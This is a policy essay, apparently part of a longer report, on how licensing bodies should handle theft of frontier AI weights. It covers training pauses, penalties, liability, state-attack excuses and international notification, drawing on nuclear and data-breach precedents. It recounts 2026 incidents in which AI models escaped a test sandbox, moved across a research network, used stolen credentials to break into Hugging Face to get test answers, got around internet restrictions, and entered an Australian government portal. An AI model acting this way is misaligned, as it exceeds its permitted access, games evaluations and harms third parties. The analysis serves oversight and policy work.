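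A theft by an outsider would not count as a covered incident. The definition includes a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, resistance to shutdown, hidden behaviour, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. None of these would apply if a spy copied the weights, at least until the department could tie a later event to the company's own system.

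The listed measures don't mention training either. They concern models that people are already using, although the list is not exhaustive. The bill also covers a system only once a company offers it to others, so a model still in training might fall outside it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) similarly questions whether the bill would cover the Hugging Face incident, which began in a structured test and involved an unreleased model. These orders, too, would bind only the developer.

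Neither bill was close to becoming law at the start of December 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee, though its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted the House to pass it before the session ended. Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, and its Republican author, Jay Obernolte, had not endorsed the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If the bills are not enacted before the new Congress convenes in January, members will have to reintroduce them.

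### The disks that never existed

In July 2004, staff at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, could not find two disks that the inventory listed as holding classified data. About a week later, a laser injured a student's eye. The director, Peter Nanos, stopped almost all work at the site, which had about 12,000 workers, so that managers could review safety and security. Low-risk work restarted within weeks, and riskier work resumed in stages into 2005.

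In January 2005 investigators concluded that the disks had never existed. Staff had only prepared bar codes for them and entered the codes in the inventory. The laboratory put the cost of the shutdown at about $121 million, and its overseeing agency gave a figure as high as $370 million. Congress's auditors considered the total uncertain.

Nanos stopped every group's work after faulty records listed disks as missing that had never existed. A developer's register of weights could produce the same mistake if software recorded a copy that it had failed to make. The licensing body should therefore check that a missing copy existed before it orders a long halt. Nanos was also responding to the injury and to what he saw as a careless attitude to safety, and the review dealt with problems besides the disks, but those problems did not require every unrelated group to stop.

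### Texas A&M's suspended laboratories

American law requires laboratories to register with the government before they handle any of the especially dangerous pathogens and toxins listed as "select agents". In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, after cleaning a chamber used for experiments with the bacteria. The rules required the university to report the infection to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), but it did not do so until April 2007, after an outside group had asked for its records. The group also discovered that the university had not reported signs that several workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever.

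On 30 June 2007 the CDC suspended all of the university's select-agent work. Inspectors then found further violations, including missing vials and experiments the CDC had not approved. The suspension lasted into 2008, and the university paid a fine.

The CDC had far better grounds for a broad halt than Los Alamos did. The university had hidden incidents for a year, so the agency could not rely on the university's account of the remaining work. A frontier developer that concealed a theft would put the licensing body in the same position, and the body might have to stop the developer's training until an outsider had inspected everything. If a developer reported the theft within a day, the body could allow unaffected sites to keep running.

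### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have recently chosen to pause training, though not because anyone stole their weights. The best-known case began in July 2026, when OpenAI tested the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model by giving them a set of hacking problems with some of their usual safeguards reduced. The models were supposed to work in isolation and could install software only through an internal service.

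According to ITPro, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, used it to move through OpenAI's research network and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They then used stolen passwords or keys, along with other previously unknown flaws, to run their own commands on its servers and reach its production database. OpenAI first tightened the controls on such tests while engineers repaired the flaws.

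Broader pauses followed in August and September.

| Developer and date | What stopped | Length or restart condition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 7 August | Internal work on its Astra model that fell short of stricter controls | Applied only to work below the new standard |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Training of its latest models by reinforcement learning for deployment | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
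| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Outside hacking tests and the riskier reinforcement-learning tasks | Several weeks for the training tasks |
| OpenAI, late September | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until OpenAI is confident that it has additional safeguards |

Reuters, Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and OpenAI's own *Path to Astra* (2026) describe OpenAI's August pauses. Anthropic announced its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a month after disclosing that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. The Press Trust of India linked OpenAI's September pause to an agent that had got around internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

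These cases suggest that a leading developer can withstand a short halt. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its largest run, although outsiders cannot tell how much earlier it might have done so without the halt. Both companies stopped the activities in which their models had misbehaved or might misbehave, but continued much of their other work.

After a theft, the licensing body would have to draw the line differently, based on where the weights are and which systems can reach them. The training method doesn't matter, because an intruder can copy the weights whether the developer trains them by reinforcement learning or any other method. The companies also decided for themselves when to restart, which may be acceptable for a voluntary pause. But a licensing body that relied on the developer's confidence would be trusting the same judgement that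 had failed before the theft.

### Four ways to stop

Full suspension would stop training, testing, internal use and customer access. It would give engineers the most freedom to rebuild, but customers would lose the service. Since the thief already has the current model, cutting off customers would protect little unless an intruder could reach the next model through the servers that run the current one.

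A freeze on new checkpoints is meant to protect the next model directly. The developer would save its latest checkpoint, move it to encrypted storage with no outside connection and stop the training run. It could still run and sell its existing models. Continuing to train without saving checkpoints would not be a good alternative, because a fault could destroy weeks of work and an intruder might still copy the weights from the chips' memory.

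Isolating the affected sites means disconnecting the breached part of the network and continuing training elsewhere. This usually causes the least delay. It works only if investigators know where the intruder has been, so it suits a developer with separate networks and complete logs. If every site uses the same administrator accounts, the intruder may also get into the site where training continues.

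Suppose the lead at stake is again six months. Each invented figure below is the expected loss from a second theft plus the delay. Full suspension, with a 10% chance of a second theft and a two-month delay, gives 0.1 × 6 + 2 = 2.6 months.

| Measure | Chance of a second theft | Delay in months | Total expected loss in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.5 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Isolate affected sites | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
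| Freeze new checkpoints | 0.15 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Full suspension | 0.1 | 2 | 2.6 |

Full suspension is better than continuing to train, as the break-even rule implies, but both narrower measures are better still. A licensing body that uses the rule to compare a full halt only with doing nothing can therefore miss the better options. With these numbers, full suspension would beat the freeze only if a second theft put more than 20 months of lead at stake. The stakes could be that high if the model automates AI research, or if the licensing body gives heavy weight to public danger.

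I would make a freeze on further training the normal response when a theft is confirmed and the intruder may still have access. If investigators can show that the breach stopped at one site, I would isolate that site instead. A credible suspicion of theft might justify a freeze of a few days while investigators check the most important logs. A longer freeze should require a written decision with an expiry date, as in the FRONTIER Act.

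The conditions for restarting training need as much care as the length of the halt. A requirement to recover the stolen copy or identify the thief could prevent a developer from ever resuming training. Even explaining the break-in may be impossible, as Microsoft found with its stolen signing key. A more practical rule would require the developer to replace its keys and credentials, rebuild the systems that can reach the weights, restore complete logging, and then let an outside team try to break in.

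Revoking a developer's licence is hard to justify as a response to the theft itself, because a developer that expected to lose its licence would have a strong reason not to report the theft. Revocation would also leave the company with less income to protect the dangerous weights it still holds, and its security staff might look for other jobs. The licensing body should revoke a licence only if the developer lied about the theft or refused to fix its security, and should first decide who will guard or destroy the remaining copies.

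## Penalties and liability, and whether a state attack excuses the licensee

A licensing body can fine a developer whose model is stolen, even if it lets the developer keep its licence, and people later harmed by the stolen model may sue the developer. In both cases, the developer pays for something a thief did. This is easy to defend if the developer neglected its security, but harder if it followed every rule and the thief was a foreign intelligence service.

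### Four penalty rules

A licence could adopt any of four rules:

- **Penalise every theft.** The licensee pays whenever someone steals its weights, however good its security was.
- **Penalise only a breach of the required standard.** A licensee that followed its approved security plan pays nothing.
- **Excuse licensees that complied and reported promptly.** All others pay.
- **Excuse all state attacks.** The licensee pays for any other theft.

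The table applies them to four invented thefts.

| What happened | Every theft | Breach only | Complied and reported | State attacks excused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer followed its plan and reported in a day; the thief was a state | Pays | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Same conduct; the thief was a criminal gang | Pays | Nothing | Nothing | Pays |
| Developer dropped a required control and reported in a day; the thief was a state | Pays | Pays | Pays | Nothing |
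| Developer followed its plan but hid the theft for a year; the thief was a criminal gang | Pays | Nothing | Pays | Pays |

Excusing all state attacks gives the strangest results, because a careless developer escapes penalty if a state stole its weights, while a careful one is penalised if anyone else did. Penalising only a breach of the security standard lets a developer hide a theft without penalty, unless the licence also penalises late reporting.

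Penalising every theft has some merit because written standards fall behind attackers. Suppose an extra control that no standard requires would cost $20 million a year and cut the annual chance of a theft from 5% to 3%. If a theft costs the developer $500 million in lost business, the control saves only $10 million a year on average, so the developer won't buy it. Adding a $2 billion fine for a theft raises the saving to 2% of $2.5 billion, or $50 million a year, so the developer will buy it. Nobody has to decide whether the developer was at fault. But the developer could also avoid the fine by keeping the theft secret, which may cost much less than preventing one.

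Neither federal bill penalises a theft as such, and neither excuses a state attack. The FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives, would fine a large developer up to $1 million a day for departing from its own safety framework, which must cover the security of its weights. A developer that switched off a promised control 90 days before a theft could owe up to $90 million, even if it reported the theft within the hour. Moran's bill, also before the House, would penalise only breaches of the reporting law. In setting the penalty, the Secretary of Commerce would have to consider the company's culpability, its past violations and any good-faith effort to comply.

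### The enemy-attack rule for reactors

The best precedent for excusing state attacks comes from a dispute over a reactor licence. In 1966 Florida Power & Light applied to build two reactors about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, wanted the Atomic Energy Commission to consider whether Cuba might bomb them. The Commission refused, and in 1967 it made its usual practice of not considering such attacks a regulation.

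That regulation, now 10 CFR 50.13, is still in force. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, an applicant for a reactor licence does not have to provide design features or other measures specifically to protect against attacks or sabotage by an enemy of the United States. The enemy can be "a foreign government or other person", according to the full text in FindLaw's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*.

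The Commission gave three main reasons. A civilian company cannot predict how an enemy will attack or design a defence against every modern weapon. The country has always left this job to the military, so that all citizens share the burden. And much of the relevant information is classified, while the rest is better kept out of public hearings. Writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, Judge McGowan (1968) accepted this reasoning in *Paul Siegel, Petitioner, v. Atomic Energy Commission*. He found no sign that Congress had wanted applicants to prove their plants safe from foreign attack, a requirement that the Commission thought would "stifle utterly" the peaceful use of nuclear power.

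Much of this applies to model weights. A developer cannot arrest spies, threaten retaliation or intercept a foreign government's messages. Even at the highest of RAND's security levels, it could still lose its weights to a determined state. A fine would make the victim pay for a national failure and take money from a company that may be competing with the thief. It would also make the developer wary of calling the intelligence agencies when it most needed them. The argument goes that if the whole country would share the cost of an air raid on a reactor, it should also share the cost of a foreign state's theft from a data centre.

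The regulation, however, covers what an applicant must build and does not excuse a licensee that loses material. McGowan wrote that an applicant still had to prove its plant secure against "his own treachery, negligence, or incapacity". He also found that Congress had wanted nuclear material in private hands kept "secure against loss or diversion". Siegel lost because he was worried about bombs. If he had been worried about stolen uranium, he would have been raising a subject that Congress had expected the Commission to deal with.

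### What a nuclear licensee must be able to defeat

The design-basis threat defines the attackers that nuclear licensees must be ready for, with one version for sabotage and another for theft of the most dangerous material. For both versions, eCFR's *Purpose and scope* describes attackers with military training who are willing to die, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and may attack in several groups at once. An employee may help them, either actively or only by passing on information. The regulation also lists vehicle bombs and "a cyber attack", but gives no further detail about the cyber attack.

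This description does not depend on who sent the attackers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained in *Design Basis Threat* (2007) that the rule focuses on the attacks they can carry out, not on their "identity, sponsorship, or nationality". It set the threat at the largest force that private guards could reasonably be expected to defeat, given that the law bars them from having the most powerful weapons. The agency also rejected the idea that any attack beyond this threat must come from an enemy of the state. If private guards gained better defences, the agency could raise the threat without contradicting the 1967 regulation.

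Some commenters wanted the agency to define clearly where the licensee's responsibility ended and the government's began, but it refused. It expected guards facing a stronger attacker to keep fighting, though less effectively, while outside help was on its way. It also said cost played no part in deciding how much protection was adequate, but could matter in choosing how to provide it.

The agency left deliberate air attacks out of the threat because other federal bodies, including the military, defend against them, World Nuclear News reported. The campaign group Public Citizen and others sued, but in 2009 a federal appeals court upheld the omission and said that adequate protection does not mean "absolute protection", according to Courthouse News.

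A licence for frontier training could describe the attacker a licensee must withstand in the same way, by budget, number of people, time, inside help and number of previously unknown software flaws. The draft SL5 standard already does part of this by specifying an attacker with 1,000 experts and $1 billion. If an attacker within the licence's description stole the weights, the licensing body would presume that the licensee's security had failed unless the licensee proved otherwise. If the attacker was stronger, the licensee would owe nothing unless it had dropped a control it had promised. The licensee would therefore not be excused if spies got in by guessing a password, but it might be if a criminal gang used three unknown flaws and a bribed engineer.

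Publishing the full description would show thieves what to exceed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps details such as specific weapons in restricted documents, which it can update without changing the regulation. Critics called this secret rulemaking. The agency replied that the public text contained every binding requirement and that the restricted documents were only guidance. A licensing body that wanted to impose fines would need to apply this distinction more strictly, since a licensee should not be fined for failing to meet a standard it had never seen.

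### Why state theft of weights needs a different answer

In 1967, a foreign air force was very unlikely to attack a Florida reactor, so excusing reactor owners from preparing for such an attack left most of their security duties in place. But foreign intelligence services are among the most likely thieves of frontier weights. If a licence excused every theft by a state, the developer would have less reason to guard against these services than against less likely thieves.

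The military argument is also weaker, because armed forces patrol the sky in peacetime but don't guard a private company's servers, and the company decides who can log in. The government could do more of this work, such as vetting staff or sharing intelligence, and the licence could then describe a stronger attacker. Until it does, excusing licensees for state attacks would leave nobody responsible for defending against them.

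A cyberattack is harder to trace to a country than a bomber is, and attribution often takes years. Equifax, the credit reporting company, discovered its data breach in July 2017, and American prosecutors charged four Chinese military officers in February 2020. The health insurer Anthem discovered a breach in January 2015, and the charges came in May 2019. Even such late charges settle little. China denied the Equifax allegations the day after Attorney General William Barr announced them, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Charges Four Chinese Military Hackers in Huge Equifax Data Breach* (2020). VOA reported that the accused had not been arrested and that American prosecutors do not normally charge members of a foreign military. If a licensing decision depended on an indictment, it might never be made.

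If a licence decision were made before the attacker was reliably identified, it would have to rely on someone's claim about who was responsible. If a state attack excused the developer, the developer would have an incentive to blame a state and might hire a security firm willing to agree. OpenAI's executives had the opposite incentive in 2023, when their belief that a hacker had no foreign ties helped justify not reporting the breach outside the company. The government could also have its own reasons to name a state or keep quiet about one, such as a trade negotiation or a secret source. Many cases would be unclear even if all the facts were known, because criminals sometimes work for intelligence services or sell to them.

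A theft by a state is also not necessarily difficult. Equifax's attackers were soldiers, according to the indictment, but they got in through a flaw the company had already been told to fix.

### Equifax and Anthem

In March 2017 Equifax received a warning about a serious flaw in the software behind its system for consumers' queries. Its security team ordered a repair, but nobody checked that the repair was made, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported. Hackers then took the personal data of about 147 million people. In July 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million, and up to $700 million, to settle claims that it had failed to take reasonable steps to secure its network, according to the FTC (2019).

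Most of the settlement money was for consumers. Equifax also paid $175 million in fines to the states and territories and a $100 million penalty to the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used the settlement to ask Congress for the power to impose civil penalties in data security cases, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2019). The settlement came seven months before the charges against the Chinese officers. If a rule had excused state attacks, regulators would have had to delay the fines or consider refunding them.

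Hackers took data on nearly 79 million people from Anthem. Investigators working for state insurance commissioners concluded with medium confidence that the attacker was acting for a foreign government, and found that Anthem's precautions had been reasonable. The commissioners imposed no fine, and Anthem agreed to improve its security.

The federal health department reached a different view of the same attack. In 2018 Anthem paid it $16 million to settle findings that the company had never analysed its risks as a whole and had weak access controls. In 2020 Anthem paid state attorneys general about $48 million more. By then American prosecutors had charged two members of a hacking group based in China, but had not accused them of working for the Chinese government, so the case is poor evidence for either side of the argument about state attacks. It does show how much a company's liability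 depends on which official judges its security, and against which standard. A licence can avoid some of that uncertainty by naming one authority and one approved plan.

### Los Alamos and Uber

The University of California ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory until June 2006. That October, police answering a drugs call at a trailer home found classified documents that a contractor's employee had taken from the laboratory. Investigators found no sign that she had passed them to a foreign power, but they found that the laboratory had left open computer ports that could be used to copy classified files.

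In July 2007 the Energy Department proposed a $3 million penalty against the university and a much smaller one against the company that had taken over the laboratory. The department could act without proof of espionage because the university had broken its security duties. The university remained responsible even after it gave up the contract. A licence could likewise keep a developer responsible for lapses discovered after it had sold a model or stopped training.

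Prosecutors personally pursued Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, over his handling of a data theft. In 2016 two hackers copied data on 57 million passengers and drivers and demanded money. Sullivan arranged to pay them $100,000 through a programme meant to reward honest researchers, and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. The FTC was already investigating an earlier Uber breach, and Sullivan had recently testified to the agency. Uber revealed the theft a year later, under a new chief executive.

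A jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, in 2022 of obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. Uber paid $148 million to the states. The hackers were ordinary criminals, but their identity had no bearing on his guilt. The case is relevant to licensing because it shows that managers can be punished personally, and their interests can differ from the company's. An executive who expects to leave in a year may not care about a fine the company pays in five years, but will probably care about a criminal record.

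### When a developer gains by reporting

A simple model helps to set the size of these penalties. Suppose the developer knows that someone has stolen its weights. Let R be the penalty if it reports the theft, C the penalty if it hides the theft and someone finds out, q the chance that someone does, and L the business it loses once the theft is known. It gains by reporting when:

R + L < q(C + L)

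The left side is the certain cost of reporting. The right side is the expected cost of silence. Solving for C gives the smallest penalty that makes a report worthwhile:

C > (R + (1 − q)L) / q

If the licence does not penalise a developer that reports, R is zero. With a 30% chance of discovery and a loss of $500 million, C must exceed 0.7 × 500 / 0.3, or about $1.17 billion. The next table gives the threshold for C at other values, with R still at zero.

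| Chance of discovery | Penalty needed if L is $50 million | Penalty needed if L is $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $950 million | $9.5 billion |
| 10% | $450 million | $4.5 billion |
| 30% | $117 million | $1.17 billion |
| 60% | $33 million | $333 million |

Raising the chance of discovery from 30% to 60% cuts the necessary penalty by more than two-thirds. Audits and whistleblower rewards may therefore do more than a larger fine, especially since courts and politicians may hesitate to impose a fine of several billion dollars. The 5% row is probably most realistic for a spy agency that uses the model in private.

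A penalty for the theft itself greatly raises the C required. With the $2 billion fine from the earlier example, a 30% chance of discovery and a $500 million loss, C would have to exceed $7.8 billion. Each dollar added to R raises the required C by more than three dollars. Even a fine for a dropped control has this effect, so a licence should reduce that fine for a developer that reports at once, but not cancel it, because then neglecting security would carry no penalty.

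The daily penalties in the federal bills would take time to grow large enough to deter. At the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day, the penalty would pass $117 million after about four months without a report and $1.17 billion after more than three years. California caps the total penalty at $1 million per violation, which would deter hardly anyone.

Daily penalties may also discourage a developer from reporting a theft it has already hidden. After 200 days, it could owe $200 million if it confesses. A licence could halve the accumulated penalty for a developer that comes forward before anyone else discovers the theft. A larger discount would make it too tempting to wait and see whether the theft is discovered.

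In the model so far, the developer loses the same amount of business whether it reports the theft or someone exposes it. But a confidential report might cost it $50 million and a public scandal $500 million. With a 30% chance of discovery, silence would cost an expected $150 million before any penalty, so the developer would report even if C were zero. Below a 10% chance, it would again report only if threatened with a penalty. Keeping reports confidential is therefore an easy way to encourage them, although the advantage shrinks if the licensing body later publishes a notice.

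Stefan Laube and Rainer Böhme are less optimistic in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (2016). In their model, an authority audits companies and punishes those that failed to report a breach, but it cannot tell from an audit whether a company hid the breach or never noticed it. Some companies are therefore punished for not reporting breaches they didn't know about. Laube and Böhme conclude that it may be hard to set a sanction at which the law does more good than harm, even on optimistic assumptions about how much reporting reduces losses.

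The simpler model above avoids this problem only by assuming that the developer knows about the theft, which a real licensing body would have to prove. An auditor could use the record of dismissed alarms to see whether an engineer had noticed a suspicious transfer and who had read her message about it. With only a few licensees, the body could also audit each one much more thoroughly than an authority that supervises thousands of companies. If the records showed only that the developer had failed to look, the right charge would be poor monitoring, with a smaller penalty than concealment.

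Of the four rules, excusing licensees that complied and reported promptly fits this arithmetic best, because it keeps R at zero for a careful developer and allows C to be very large.

### Suing over harm done with a stolen model

Fines go to the government rather than to victims. Suppose a criminal uses a stolen model to break into a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The family is unlikely to find the criminal, so it sues the developer for negligence. The family would have to show that the developer owed the patient a duty of care, broke that duty, and so caused the death.

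Courts are often reluctant to make one party pay for another's deliberate crime. American law makes an exception when the conduct was careless because it created a risk of that crime. In *Kush v. City of Buffalo* (1983), two teenagers working at a school stole chemicals from an unsecured laboratory and left them in bushes, where a younger child found them and was burned. New York's highest court held the school authorities liable because they had a duty to keep such chemicals from people who might misuse them.

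Victims of the Oklahoma City bombing had less success suing a fertiliser maker. In 1998 a federal appeals court treated the bombers' crime as an independent cause of the damage. The company had lawfully sold a common product, and turning it into a bomb took planning and skill. A developer would argue that its stolen model also needed a determined criminal to make it dangerous. The family would answer that the developer could hardly call the crime unforeseeable, because it had published a framework that listed this misuse as a reason to guard the weights.

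Juries may be willing to blame the custodian for an attack. In 2005 a New York jury assigned 68% of the fault for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing to the Port Authority, which owned the building, and 32% to the bombers. The state's highest court dismissed the claim in 2011 because the Port Authority was a public body making decisions about policing. A private developer could not use that defence.

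The family would find causation harder to prove than foreseeability. They would have to show that the criminal used the stolen model and that a freely available model would not have worked just as well. If police seized the criminal's files, a provenance test could help prove the first point. The second would become harder to prove as open models improved.

### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, the victims would not have to prove carelessness. Courts apply it to activities that remain very dangerous however careful people are, such as storing explosives. In 1973, thieves blew up an explosives storage site near Anchorage, Alaska, to hide their theft. The site's owners argued that the thieves' crime should excuse them from liability. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), the state's supreme court disagreed and held the owners liable for damage to nearby property, whether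 or not they had been careful.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed treating the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity of this kind. For stolen weights, this has the same appeal as penalising every theft, since a developer that must pay for all the harm will look for protection that no standard yet requires. Courts might resist the comparison because most frontier models are used for far more ordinary work than explosives are, and a legislature would probably have to settle the point.

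Either kind of liability can discourage reporting. Suppose a developer sees a 2% chance that someone will use its stolen model to cause $50 billion of harm. If it reports the theft, investigators could later link the harm to the stolen model, so its expected liability is $1 billion. If it stays silent and victims have only a 30% chance of tracing the harm to it, its expected liability is $300 million. A use restriction would keep the report out of court, but victims could still use the developer's logs.

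A cap on damages for developers that report promptly could reverse this. With a cap of $5 billion, the expected liability after a report would be $100 million, less than the cost of not reporting. Victims would bear the other $45 billion unless a public fund paid it, so a cap without a fund would be hard to justify.

The FRONTIER Act would give the independent organisations that verify the largest developers' safety frameworks immunity from suits over catastrophic harm. The only exception would be for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill gives the developer no such immunity, and it leaves generally applicable state laws in place, probably including negligence law. If a verifier had carelessly approved weak protection for the weights, the victims could sue only the developer.

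### Nuclear liability for stolen material

Nuclear law has dealt with stolen material since the 1960s. Under the Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage (1963), the operator of a nuclear installation is liable for damage caused by material from that installation, even if the operator was not at fault. Victims can sue only the operator, so they don't have to work out which supplier or contractor made the mistake. In return, a country may cap the operator's liability, though the operator must carry insurance.

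Theft does not end this liability. The convention's original text gives victims ten years from the incident to claim, but for stolen material they must also claim within 20 years of the theft. The operator is excused if the damage was directly due to armed conflict, hostilities, civil war or insurrection. Peacetime spying probably fits none of these, so a foreign state's involvement would not always excuse the operator. A licence could likewise excuse damage due to war but not every act by a foreign state. Its time limit could be much shorter, perhaps ending once freely available models were equally dangerous.

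The United States is not a party to the Vienna Convention and has its own liability system under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Reactor licensees must show "financial protection", which the Code of Federal Regulations defines as the ability to pay damages and the cost of investigating and defending claims. A large reactor site carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country contributes, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The act covers accidents that result from theft or sabotage at a plant or in transit, but excludes claims arising from an act of war. The case most like a stolen model is a bomb that thieves build elsewhere from the material months later, and it is less clear whether the act would cover that.

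If five licensees formed the shared pool, each could carry $1 billion of insurance and promise up to $2 billion more after a theft from any of them, including itself. That would make $11 billion available after a single theft. Each developer would also have a reason to warn the others and to complain about a competitor's weak security. But a pool of five is fragile, because one theft could take $2 billion from each of four careful companies, and the robbed company might go bankrupt before it paid its share.

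### War exclusions in insurance

Insurers have also cited state involvement as a reason not to pay. In June 2017 the destructive program NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The American and British governments later blamed the Russian military. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies, but its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action". A New Jersey court ruled for Merck, and an appeals court agreed in 2023, because the exclusion was about military action and Merck was a civilian company far from any fighting. The parties settled in January 2024.

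Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or its security. A quiet theft of weights would not stop a country from functioning, but an insurer could argue that it had impaired national security. The policies must also explain how the parties will decide whether a state was responsible. Under some of the market's model clauses, the parties first consider whether the government of the country where the attacked computers are located has blamed a state. Until that government decides, the insurer can rely on a reasonable inference.

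If a licence excused state attacks, a developer could tell the licensing body that a foreign state had taken the weights while telling its insurer that nobody could be sure. The licensing body could remove the incentive to blame a state by judging the attack on its difficulty instead of on who carried it out. The developer would still have an incentive to tell its insurer that the attacker was unknown, so a licence that requires insurance should say whether the policy must cover theft by a state. Insurers may not offer that cover at a price developers can afford. The government would then have to provide it, as it already does for part of the risk of terrorism, or accept that people harmed by state theft, the kind a licence most needs to prevent, might get no compensation.

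## Who must be told in other countries

The people harmed by a stolen model may live outside the country that licensed it. Their government could help them, for example by asking hospitals to install software updates early, but only if it knew about the theft. The American laws and bills on stolen weights don't appear to require the US government to tell anyone abroad.

No international body licenses frontier training. Several proposals would create one, modeled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Such a body would need to be told when a licensee's weights are stolen, but one of its members might have stolen them.

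### Why the body should know

Every member is exposed to a stolen model, wherever the theft happened. The body would also need reports of theft to judge whether its security conditions work. Suppose it has approved the same method of isolating weights at five developers in three countries, and a thief defeats that method at one of them. If the body is not told, it will keep approving the method and the other four developers will keep relying on it.

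Members would also have reason to distrust one another. A government might prefer to hide the theft of its leading AI company's weights if the news could halt training. If other members suspected this, they would be less willing to accept limits on their own developers.

A notice could also keep one government from mistaking a crime for an attack by another. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that an AI agent's intrusion into sensitive infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. The same problem would arise if criminals used a stolen American model against China's power grid, because Chinese investigators might recognise the model and blame the United States. An earlier notice of the theft would make an American denial easier to believe, although a government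 planning an attack could also invent a theft as cover.

### Why governments would hesitate

A detailed report explains how to break into a frontier developer, and each additional government that receives it increases the chance of a leak. If each recipient had an independent 2% chance of leaking the report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with five recipients and 45% with 30.

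If a member state stole the weights, it would learn even more from the report than from a public announcement, including which transfers investigators have traced. Uninvolved members would learn the method, and some might use it.

Governments guard evidence about the attacker even more closely. It may come from an informant or an intercepted message, so naming the right country could alert that country's spies that they are being watched. These are strong reasons to withhold the method and the suspect's name, but much weaker reasons to hide the fact that a dangerous model has been stolen.

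### What nuclear agreements require

Four nuclear arrangements deal with parts of this problem.

| Arrangement | What leads to a notice | Who receives it | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA model safeguards agreement (INFCIRC/153), paragraph 68 | A state believes that more than an agreed amount of material is or may be lost, or containment has changed so that someone could remove material | The IAEA, without delay | Yes, once a state concludes such an agreement |
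| IAEA Incident and Trafficking Database | Loss, theft, trafficking or other unauthorised activity | The IAEA and participating states | No |
| Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material | Theft or a credible threat of it | States that appear to be concerned, as soon as possible, and international organisations where appropriate | Yes, for its parties |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986) | An accident whose radioactive release may cross a border and matter for another state's safety | States that may be affected and the IAEA, at once | Yes, for its parties |

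Paragraph 68 is the closest match for a suspected compromise of weights. Its second condition concerns containment, so a state may have to send a special report before anyone knows whether material is missing. An equivalent rule for AI could apply when an intruder gains control of a server that holds decrypted weights, even without proof that the intruder copied them.

The model agreement also keeps what states report confidential. The IAEA may not pass the information to other states, but it may give specific details about how the agreement is working to its governing board and the staff who need them. However, the agreement was written for countries without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises have separate agreements that cover only the civilian facilities they choose to offer. A similar exemption for AI would defeat the purpose of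 a reporting agreement, because the United States and China, which have the leading developers, are the countries most likely to demand it.

Under the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, the robbed state decides which other states appear to be concerned, so it can leave out a suspected thief. If another state asks for help in recovering stolen material, the parties must cooperate as far as feasible, but they may withhold information whose release would endanger their national security or the protection of the material. This discretion makes the convention easier to join, but it also lets a secretive government disclose little.

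The early notification convention followed the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly for almost three days after the explosion. By then, radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant. Stolen weights would set off no alarms abroad, so other countries would depend far more on the home government to tell them. The convention also requires each party to name a contact point for notices, and the IAEA must keep its own available around the clock.

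The trafficking database is slower and broader. It held more than 4,000 incidents by the end of 2024, and officials can use them to spot patterns, such as repeated thefts during transport. A similar database for AI could collect reports of attempts to steal weights, without naming the developers, from states that would never agree to a binding duty to report.

All four arrangements deal with governments, so a licensee would report to its national authority, which would decide whether to notify the international body. The treaty would need a separate deadline for this second step, perhaps 24 hours after the national authority receives the report. Otherwise a government could take a month to pass on a report that the developer filed within an hour.

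### The Medicare notice

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. The agent did not take any model weights, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. The case is still relevant because a company in one country had information that another country's government needed.

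The dates below are in Australian time and come mainly from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the break-in | Up to 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | At least 29 |
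| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 1 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, tell the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, and take the portal offline | 4 |
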